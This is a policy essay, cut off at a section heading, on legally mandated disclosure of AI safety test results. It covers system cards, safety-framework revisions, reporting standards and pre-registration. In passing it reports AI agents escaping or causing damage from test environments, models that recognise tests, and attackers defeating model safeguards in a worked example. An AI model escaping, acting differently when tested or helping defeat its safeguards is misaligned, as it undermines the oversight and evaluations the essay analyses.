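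But the filing presents these dangers as threats to the company. Anthropic warns that developing models faster than it can make them safe "could adversely affect our business", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping AI under control as a fairly ordinary problem. This is to be expected, because the filing is meant to help people value shares.

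Long lists of risks also protect the company, because investors who were warned cannot easily complain later. Companies therefore have a reason to warn of everything, and readers cannot tell from a warning that something could happen whether tests have already found it. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing security failures as a mere possibility when it had already discovered one in its social network, Google+. A developer that warns that its agents "could" escape, when some already have, may face a similar lawsuit if the escape is material to investors.

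Companies volunteer little in ordinary filings. Strauss and colleagues examined over 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, and found that about two thirds were overwhelmingly positive. They also cite an analysis that found 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports, but academic research has found that such passages are often boilerplate.

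The paper's proposal would leave out most safety evaluations. It would require companies to report AI problems that affect their operations, customers or finances. It is designed to avoid what the paper calls abstract capabilities. A model failure that forced a bank to compensate thousands of customers would qualify. A test showing that an unreleased model could help make a pathogen probably would not, although the public would benefit most from hearing about it before anyone had used the model.

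Investors may also be unable or unwilling to act on what they learn. Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who disliked a safety result could sell their shares but not outvote the founders. The 93 pages of risks did not deter buyers, since the shares rose by more than a third on the first day. Buyers may have already known about the dangers, or expected other people to bear most of the harm.

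Finally, developers that remain private are subject to the ban on fraud, as the case against Nate's founder shows, but they do not have to publish annual reports as listed companies do. Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for large companies to raise money without going public, and want Congress to reverse those changes. That would help with OpenAI, which is private, but it would not make any developer publish its test results. Alphabet and Meta are already listed, and no SEC rule specifically requires them to say how their models scored on a test of biological risk.

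A stock market listing is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to publish safety results, but it could help enforce one. If a listed developer publishes a false system card and its shares fall when the truth comes out, its shareholders can sue without waiting for the attorney general to act.

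## What do AI developers' published safety reports show and leave out?

Developers were publishing system cards and safety frameworks before any law required it, so a duty to publish can only add what those documents lack. Researchers have studied them mostly by recording which topics each document covers and in how much detail. This method reveals omitted topics, vague descriptions and missing results, but it rarely shows whether a claim is true, because outsiders do not have the internal test records. Turner's team could check published results on antidepressants because it had the FDA's files.

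### Results with and without safeguards

Test results for a model without its safeguards show what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around the safeguards, while results with the safeguards on show how well they hold. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked which of these two kinds of results six developers had published, mainly for models from 2024.

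| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for an undefined "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear: one sentence on weapons risks | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | No | Brief |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Google's omission mattered because the company let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on data they chose, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Google's published results therefore showed little about what a determined customer could get from the model.

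Bowen and colleagues also ran a small test to show why readers need both figures. They could not get models without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for models with safeguards to answer. They had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The 60% cut-off for dangerous knowledge was only an illustration, so the test also cannot show which models were too dangerous to release.

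These models are now old, and the leading developers' system cards have grown. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), GPT-5's card covers attacks by several outside organisations, biological risk, hacking and deception, while Claude 4.5's covers risks from agents and attempts to cheat on tasks. The improvement is uneven across the industry. In the 100 model cards the paper examined, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often less than half the time.

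### Percentages without counts

A long system card can still leave out the figures readers need to judge a result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found only one measured result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of attempts.

A good result is more reassuring when testers have made more attempts. If they attack a model 20 times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below 14%. After 2,000 independent failures, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.15%. The developer could truthfully write "our testers found no harmful outputs" in both cases.

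None of the nine documents showed how similar the attempts were to one another. Testers learn less from 50 rewordings of one idea than from 50 different ideas. By a standard formula, the effective number of attempts is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total, m is the number in each group of similar attempts, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. If 1,000 attempts consist of 20 ideas with 50 rewordings each, and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 39 independent attempts.

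*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found related gaps at 13 companies. Most companies reported tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on a test's harmful requests may refuse all of them and still comply with slightly different ones.

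### Did developers become less open?

The same index scores each company out of 100 for openness on topics from its training data to the effects of its products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised many of the 100 indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted a report, often with facts it had never published before, but in 2025 six did not, so Wan and colleagues gathered the information on those six themselves. Six companies already in the index lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), so the new companies do not explain the whole decline, though some of those losses may come from the new indicators.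 Clearer evidence of reduced disclosure is that AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The score is also a poor measure of openness about safety, since a company can earn points by disclosing its energy use while withholding a bad result on hacking. But the ranking does give some evidence about companies' motives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If unravelling worked well, staying silent would hurt these companies enough to give them a strong reason to disclose more.

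Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Wan and colleagues report this as a difference between groups, which does not show that the law caused it. Companies chose whether to sign, and the more open ones may have been more willing. The code was also only months old. The difference came mostly from disclosures about how people may use the models, such as usage policies. The AI Act's main public requirement, however, is a summary of training data, which remained one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

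### Missing and late reports

Outsiders can spot a missing result most easily when the developer has said what it will assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in the framework to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for each danger. The Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

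OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI says the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. Relying on the older framework is a reasonable defence for hacking and weapons if the two frameworks call for equivalent assessments. The defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

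Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out or never assigned them. It may have broken SB 53's duty to summarise the results in the first case, or the duty to follow its own framework in the second. The law helped the Midas Project make the accusation by requiring OpenAI to publish a framework that others could compare with the cards. Anyone can check whether a tier is in the document, whereas the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a sentence meant.

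Developers can also release a product before publishing its safety report. Bowen and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) notes that OpenAI rated the model behind Deep Research, its research tool, as "medium" risk while promising to publish the safety evaluations later. Until then, customers had the rating without any evidence for it. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their report when they release a new frontier model.

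Many widely used products fall outside that rule. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited the public documents of 14 image and video generators for information about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to CSAM. The other companies may have had safeguards they did not describe. CSAM does not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

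In their study of open models, Chae and colleagues found that the number of safety-related words in a model card depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta and Google used such words more often than Alibaba's Qwen team. Word counts are a crude measure, but the pattern suggests that company policy affects how much developers write about safety more than user demand does.

System cards can also leave out how a company uses AI internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a card published with a model may not mention internal uses unconnected with that model, such as continuing AI research. It favours separate reports at regular intervals. California's confidential summaries of internal risks also come at regular intervals.

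### Frameworks with few firm promises

If a developer's safety framework is vague, readers cannot tell from even a complete system card whether the developer kept its promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

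To see what was achievable, they also calculated the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best existing framework on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

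At least one developer has already made each promise that counts towards the combined score. This largely answers the possible objection that nuclear power is an unfair standard for such a young industry. The gap is widest for governance, even though companies can copy established arrangements from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Most frameworks scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Under several frameworks, developers judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which would let standards fall across the industry without any developer breaking its own policy.

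Scoring these frameworks requires judgement, and Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the developer honoured it. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. SB 53 nevertheless uses them to hold companies to account.

### Changes that developers do not announce

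Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, often without a clear justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. The study covers the 12 developers that published frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Seven had released at least two labelled versions.

Zhu split each older version into commitments, meaning statements that the developer will, may or already does follow some practice. Zhu then looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changing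 "will" to "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not.

The next step was to read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and place each material change in one of three categories:

- Announced: the account identifies the change and its direction, at least for a specific group of commitments.
- Partially announced: the account names the commitment or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed.
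- Silent: the account does not identify the change even in general terms.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. xAI had published no account of the changes for any of its four pairs, so the rates of unannounced change cover only the other eight. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 30%.

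Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with a reference only to "historical rates". This removed both the number and the comparison period, although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that makes outside evaluation discretionary. Its 12-item changelog did not include this change.

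Longer explanations did not reliably disclose more of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its largest revision but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less unannounced, though eight pairs are too few to establish this.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately, and including them lowers the share to just under half. The method counts a mixed change as a weakening, and without the mixed changes the share falls from 75% to 70%. It also treats every change as equally important, so these percentages don't measure how much weaker the frameworks became.

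Developers were less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers mentioned the subjects of weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but were less likely to tell readers that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may simply be proudest of what they added.

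The study's main weakness is its reliance on language models. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain and disputed cases. Claude models checked the results in further runs, but no second person coded the documents independently. The reliance on Claude is more concerning because Anthropic is one of the companies studied.

The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether developers had announced them. Two newer Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's coding on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. On this sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the newer models' coding and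 58% under Zhu's. The exact figure of 64% is therefore less certain than the finding that developers leave much of what they change unclear.

Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers Zhu's strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The rates leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit) and so had no hidden changes by definition.

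### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. The EU code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either with a general explanation that leaves readers to find the individual changes. Zhu proposes that the law should also require a list of every material change to a commitment, stating whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form readers can check against the text.

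Readers can use ordinary software to find the changes between two versions, but only if both are available. Zhu had to get 14 of the 52 files in the collection from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. Developers had replaced nine files without changing the web address or version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of a separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. A rule requiring developers to list changes would therefore also need to require them to keep old versions public.

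A developer could satisfy Zhu's proposal with almost no effort by publishing a redline. Zhu tested this on one small Anthropic revision, in which five of 61 commitments had changed materially or were new. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. But a redline marks a weakened safeguard and a corrected comma in the same way, so the important edits could be hard to find in a major revision. A list of material changes solves this problem but lets the developer decide what is material, a word that SB 53 does not define. Requiring both would be sensible, because readers could use the redline to check the list, and a developer that has the old and new texts can produce both easily.

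This duty would reveal when developers weaken their promises, but it would not stop them from doing so. It could also give them another reason to make few firm commitments, since they would then have fewer changes to list.

### Why SB 53's effect is hard to measure

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Zhu rightly does not attribute the rise to the law, because with only eight revisions the difference could have many causes. Comparable studies of system cards still seem to be lacking, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have several problems.

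SB 53's main duties apply to only a few large companies, and each produces few documents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, so some may publish only one revision a year. If researchers compared three covered developers with three others, there would be a one in 20 probability that all three covered developers improved more than any of the others by chance alone.

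Developers also reported voluntarily before California passed SB 53. In a passage of the law that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers whose system cards already contain the required information would comply without writing anything new. The law might therefore work mainly by stopping these developers from disclosing less. The transparency index suggests that reporting got worse in 2025. If it would have kept getting worse without the law, a level trend after January 2026 would mean the law had worked, but a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

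Other causes of change in the reports coincided with SB 53. The EU's rules apply to many of the same developers, and New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's. New models can do more dangerous things, which gives developers more to report. The attack on Hugging Face brought developers closer scrutiny midway through SB 53's first year. Some developers may also have changed their reports after Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, before it took effect.

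The methods researchers used to study sustainability mandates do not transfer easily to AI. Those researchers could compare companies in different countries, but an AI developer usually publishes one system card for the whole world, so no version is unaffected by California's law. They could also compare European companies just above and below 500 employees, but too few AI developers have revenues near $500 million for the same approach to work.

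Comparing topics within the same system card is more promising. SB 53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but not on most other harms, such as bias. If the share of test results with full counts and methods rises from 40% to 60% for catastrophic risks and from 30% to 40% for other harms, the law's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 10 percentage points. This estimate excludes the effects of anything that affects the whole card, such as a new writing team or a general increase in scrutiny.

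The estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the law, which may not be true. Models' hacking abilities have grown quickly, and that alone could lead developers to write more about hacking. Developers might also move staff from other topics to those the law covers, which would make the law's benefit look larger than it is. Researchers would need several years of cards from before the law to see whether the two groups were following similar trends. To separate California's effect from Europe's, they could look at harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers but which rarely meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

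Even this design measures only how much developers disclose, and a detailed card can still mislead. The EU's AI Office is best placed to measure truthfulness the way researchers did for antidepressants, because it receives developers' full model reports. It could give experts the public and confidential versions with the dates removed, and ask them to count the unfavourable results that the public version omits or plays down. If it has enough reports from before 2026, it could also check whether this became less common.

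California could instead create a comparison group at random. For each new model, officials could randomly choose some topics and tell the developer before release that they will check its claims about those topics against its internal records. If those claims are more accurate than claims about the other topics, the prospect of checks is the likely reason. This would measure the effect of enforcement, not of the whole law, and the state might need new powers to see the records. There is still time to plan for it, since California still has basic choices to make about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

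## What should a duty to disclose AI evaluations require?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but it does not define what a summary must contain. California is still working out how to apply the law, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) expects the state's early choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years. Any government that writes such a duty has to decide what triggers it, which tests it covers and whether developers must register those tests in advance. It also has to decide what developers must report, how they must connect results to claims, who sees the evidence, what they may redact and when they must update their disclosures.

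### Three gaps that weaken disclosure laws

Laws on training data show how these choices can go wrong. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in rules such as California's AB 2013. Each fallacy leaves a gap between a law and its purpose.

A disclosure law has a specification gap if the information it requires cannot achieve the law's goal. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. People who want to know whether it includes their own would need to search the data, and no current law requires developers to let them. Disclosure of safety test results has the same problem. If the goal is to let outsiders judge whether an attacker could misuse a model, a statement that the model "stayed below our threshold" is of little use, though it might satisfy SB 53.

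The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as their example because campaigners often call for "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both gave up random checks. SB 53 has a similar weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Claims about tests are somewhat easier to check than claims about training data, since outsiders can repeat many tests on a released model but can rarely tell from it what data the developer used.

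Even accurate, well-enforced disclosure may not change what companies do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. AI developers could likewise warn of every imaginable danger.

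This gap only partly applies to safety test results. Customers who dislike a model's training data have few alternatives, because most large models learn from much the same internet text, whereas safety results can differ a lot between models. But customers may not care about dangers to other people, and few of them can interpret a biology benchmark. Shen and colleagues recommend that laws pursue one clear goal, require a standard format and involve journalists, academics and other intermediaries who can explain the information. A duty to disclose safety tests should therefore serve expert readers first.

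### What triggers the duty?

A public release is the easiest trigger for disclosure to enforce, because everyone can see it happen. Disclosure at release also gives customers the results when they are deciding whether to use the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need an earlier trigger because the developer cannot take back copies. A regulator should receive the report on these models before the release.

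A disclosure duty that applies only at release misses models that developers use only internally, and an incident with OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a model can do damage from inside a test environment. But developers change their internal models constantly, and a public report on each one would reveal unannounced products. California instead requires confidential summaries at regular intervals, which is a sensible compromise. The rule would be stronger if developers also had to publish the internal results once they released the model.

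Major updates are harder to define. A developer can make a model much more dangerous without retraining it, for instance by giving it a command line. The law could therefore require a short, fixed set of tests after each update, and a full new report if a score rises by more than the test's margin of error or the developer weakens a safeguard. The developer should compare each score with the one in the last full report, not with the previous version's. Otherwise it could make five updates that each add two points, all within the margin of error, and never have to report the ten-point rise.

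Lawmakers must also decide which developers to cover. California and the EU base this on the amount of computation used in training, which spares most small companies but leaves out many open-weight models, as Chae and colleagues point out. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would close this gap for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The rules would cover papers on models above the same thresholds, and any paper that reports a test for help with weapons, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the test found.

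This suits a conference, because researchers want to publish. But a law that imposed the duty when a developer tested for danger would give small companies a reason not to test, the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified. It would be better to require many developers to run a cheap screening test, and to require a full report only if the model does well on it.

This would also limit the costs for smaller developers, which are a serious objection to a broad duty. Writing a report is cheap compared with testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* found that many of its sample answers to its own questions took only a few sentences. The expensive parts are preparing a version of the model without safeguards and paying skilled people to attack the safeguards, and a small developer would have to do this only after a worrying screening result. A company that adapts another developer's model could cite that developer's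 results on dangerous abilities, provided its own training had not added to those abilities. It would have to test the safeguards again, because further training can remove them.

### Which tests count?

SB 53 covers only assessments under the developer's own framework, which is easy to apply but lets the developer decide which tests to report.

Officials could name the tests instead, which would make results comparable and any missing result obvious. But developers may then train their models to do well on the named tests without making them any safer. STREAM cites research finding that companies tried several variants of a model to get good scores on particular benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, but companies could do the same with safety tests. Officials could pair each public test with a private one that covers the same danger and changes regularly. If a model refuses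 98% of the requests in the public test but only 80% of comparable requests in the private one, its developer has probably trained it to do well on the public test.

A third option is to require developers to disclose every test that bears on a listed danger. This stops a developer from running ten tests and publishing only the best result, but the law has to define a test in a way that excludes, for example, an engineer typing three questions into an unfinished model. One workable rule would count every run of a defined set of tasks on a model that the developer later releases or uses internally, including near-final versions. It should also count runs that the developer stopped early, since a developer could otherwise avoid disclosure by abandoning any test that was going badly.

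The best arrangement combines the last two options. Officials would name a few core tests, and developers would also report their own. For each test that played no part in its decision, a developer would need to write only one line giving the date, the model version, the score and the reason it didn't rely on the test.

### Should developers register tests in advance?

Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60% on a hacking test would mean its model is dangerous. The model scores 62%. The developer then decides the threshold should be 65% and truthfully reports that the model scored below it. Readers cannot detect the change unless someone recorded the original threshold.

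Developers would create that record by registering each test before running it. The registration would give the test's name, the main measure, the threshold and how the developer plans to elicit the model's capabilities. Drug companies already register clinical trials in a similar way, and the rules could borrow their distinction between planned outcomes and later findings. A developer could still report an unplanned analysis if it labelled the analysis as unplanned.

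The main objection to registration is that AI testing moves much faster than drug trials. Developers often improve a test while running it, and a rule that froze every detail could force them to repeat a method they knew was poor. Dated amendments would solve most of this. A developer that found its model had misinterpreted the instructions could rewrite them, register the change and report both scores. Early experiments need no registration, because it matters mainly for tests used to decide whether to release or deploy a model.

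Developers could file registrations confidentially with a regulator and publish them later with the results. Competitors would then learn nothing about an unreleased model, and readers could still compare the plan with the report. STREAM does not require registration, but it asks developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after the test. It also asks what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this in advance.

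### What should each report contain?

STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is the most detailed answer so far. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which cover the threat, how the test works and who grades it, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and the developer's interpretation. Not all criteria apply to every test, because some concern human graders and others automated ones.

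Each STREAM criterion has a minimum for half a point and a stricter standard for a full point. For example, a developer gets half a point for describing what a score implies about a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must give the scores that would indicate or rule out the ability, briefly justify them and state when it chose them. STREAM also favours precise questions over vague ones, so that developers can't as easily give empty answers. It asks what expertise the question-writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answers, not just how the developer built the test.

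The table adapts STREAM's criteria for a legal duty and adds two requirements. STREAM covers which safeguards were active but does not require all three results in the second row. The last row is also an addition, because STREAM assesses only the tests that a report includes.

| Item | What the developer should report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested and how it differs from the released one | An early version may be less capable |
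| Safeguards | Results without them, with them, and after attempts to defeat them | A low score may mean that the model refused, not that it was unable |
| Elicitation | Tools, time, extra training and the testers' skill | Weak testing makes a capable model look harmless |
| Attempts | The number of tasks, the attempts at each, and whether the score is an average or the best | A single attempt may hide what a patient attacker would get |
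| Uncertainty | The number of runs and a margin of error | Readers may mistake chance for a real difference |
| Baseline | How experts or novices did on the same test | Nobody can tell whether 60% is a high score |
| Threshold | The score that would signal danger, and when the developer set it | The developer can move it after seeing the result |
| Other tests | Every test that it ran but did not rely on, and why | The published tests may be the favourable ones |

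*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. At least one developer had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that apply to single tests, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But the best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the conditions that would disprove its conclusions.

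Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the study added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favours Gemini.)

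Test format can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version had probably become too easy to tell the two models apart. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a warning about the format would have helped readers.

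Tests of a model without safeguards can also understate its abilities. Most developers train their models to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they may have to make a version without safeguards for the test. Doing so can damage the model's abilities. STREAM notes that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, which suggests that the versions without safeguards understated what the models could do. A developer should therefore disclose how it made the version without safeguards and how that version performs on ordinary tasks.

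Some people argue that if tests show a model cannot do anything dangerous even without safeguards, it hardly matters how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results show whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model does become dangerous. This is a good reason to run refusal tests, but a weaker reason to delay the release of a harmless model. A law could let developers publish refusal results after release if the model without safeguards falls well below the danger threshold.

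STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a report can meet all of them and still describe a terrible test. They also apply only to benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. STREAM suggests that extending them to hacking would be fairly easy, but experiments that measure how much a model helps human volunteers would need further questions. Legislators can use STREAM to decide what developers must write down, but they need other rules to make sure that the tests are good.

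### A worked example

Suppose that a developer tests a model on 200 hazardous tasks. It announces that the model "completed only 3% of hazardous tasks". A reader would naturally conclude that the model can hardly do these things, or at least that its safeguards stop almost everyone who tries. The full results are less reassuring:

| Condition | Tasks completed | 95% margin of error | What the result measures |
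|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 140 of 200 (70%) | 63–76% | What the model can do |
| With safeguards, ordinary requests | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1–6% | What a casual user would get |
| With safeguards, after a determined attempt to defeat them | 110 of 200 (55%) | 48–62% | What a skilled attacker could get |

The report adds that human experts completed 100 of the same tasks and that the developer set a limit of 20 tasks for the third condition before testing began.

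Without safeguards, the model scored 70% and did better than the experts. The safeguards cut its score to 3% on ordinary requests, a 96% reduction, but only to 55% against the determined attempt, a 21% reduction. A different model could also score 3% with safeguards, but only 4% without them and 4% after an attack. That model would be close to harmless on these tasks. Readers who see only the 3% figure cannot distinguish the two models.

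Even together, the first two rows would mislead readers, because they show a dangerous model that consistently refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues say such a model may be safe to offer online with suitable restrictions. They therefore want developers to report a third kind of test, which measures how hard the safeguards are to get around. In this example, that test shows that the model fails the developer's own standard for release.

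The table would support a claim like this:

"Without safeguards, our model completed 140 of 200 hazardous tasks, compared with 100 for human experts. With safeguards, it completed 6 in response to ordinary requests. After two specialists spent 40 hours trying to defeat the safeguards, the model completed 110, exceeding the limit of 20 that we set beforehand. The safeguards blocked most ordinary requests in this test but would not reliably stop a skilled and determined attacker."

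In the claim, 110 is the result of one particular effort. Other attackers might have more time or better ideas, so the danger could be greater. But 55% is a share of tasks, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If a real attack needed five such tasks in a row and the model had an independent 55% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 5% of the time. An attacker who could retry each step would do much better. The developer would need further evidence to estimate harm from the test result, so it is right that the claim doesn't include an estimate.

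### How should developers connect results to claims?

A developer can publish a complete table of test results and still write "our model is safe" underneath it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim inventory to prevent this. Authors would list each safety claim they make in a paper and state what it covers, what evidence a reader would need to evaluate it, who may see that evidence and what remains uncertain.

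The inventory covers conclusions, not bare scores. A statement such as "The model refused 94% of requests" needs an entry only if the paper draws a conclusion from it, for example that the safeguards are adequate or that the developer should release the model.

Each entry includes a scope statement with four parts:

- which version of the model the testers used
- whether they tested it offline or in real use
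- which other components were running, such as filters or human reviewers
- what could make the result wrong, such as errors by an automated grader or a model that recognises the test

A disclosure law could adopt the inventory with little change. In the worked example, the entry for "our model is safe" would have to cite the third row of the table, and readers would see at once that the evidence contradicts the claim. The inventory would also help enforce a ban on misleading statements, because a court could compare what an executive said in an interview with the evidence the company had listed. The law should bar developers from making stronger claims elsewhere than their inventories support.

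Some developers would respond by making no claims, and an inventory alone cannot prevent that. The law should therefore also require developers to state a conclusion about each danger it lists, even if the conclusion is that they do not know.

### Who sees the evidence?

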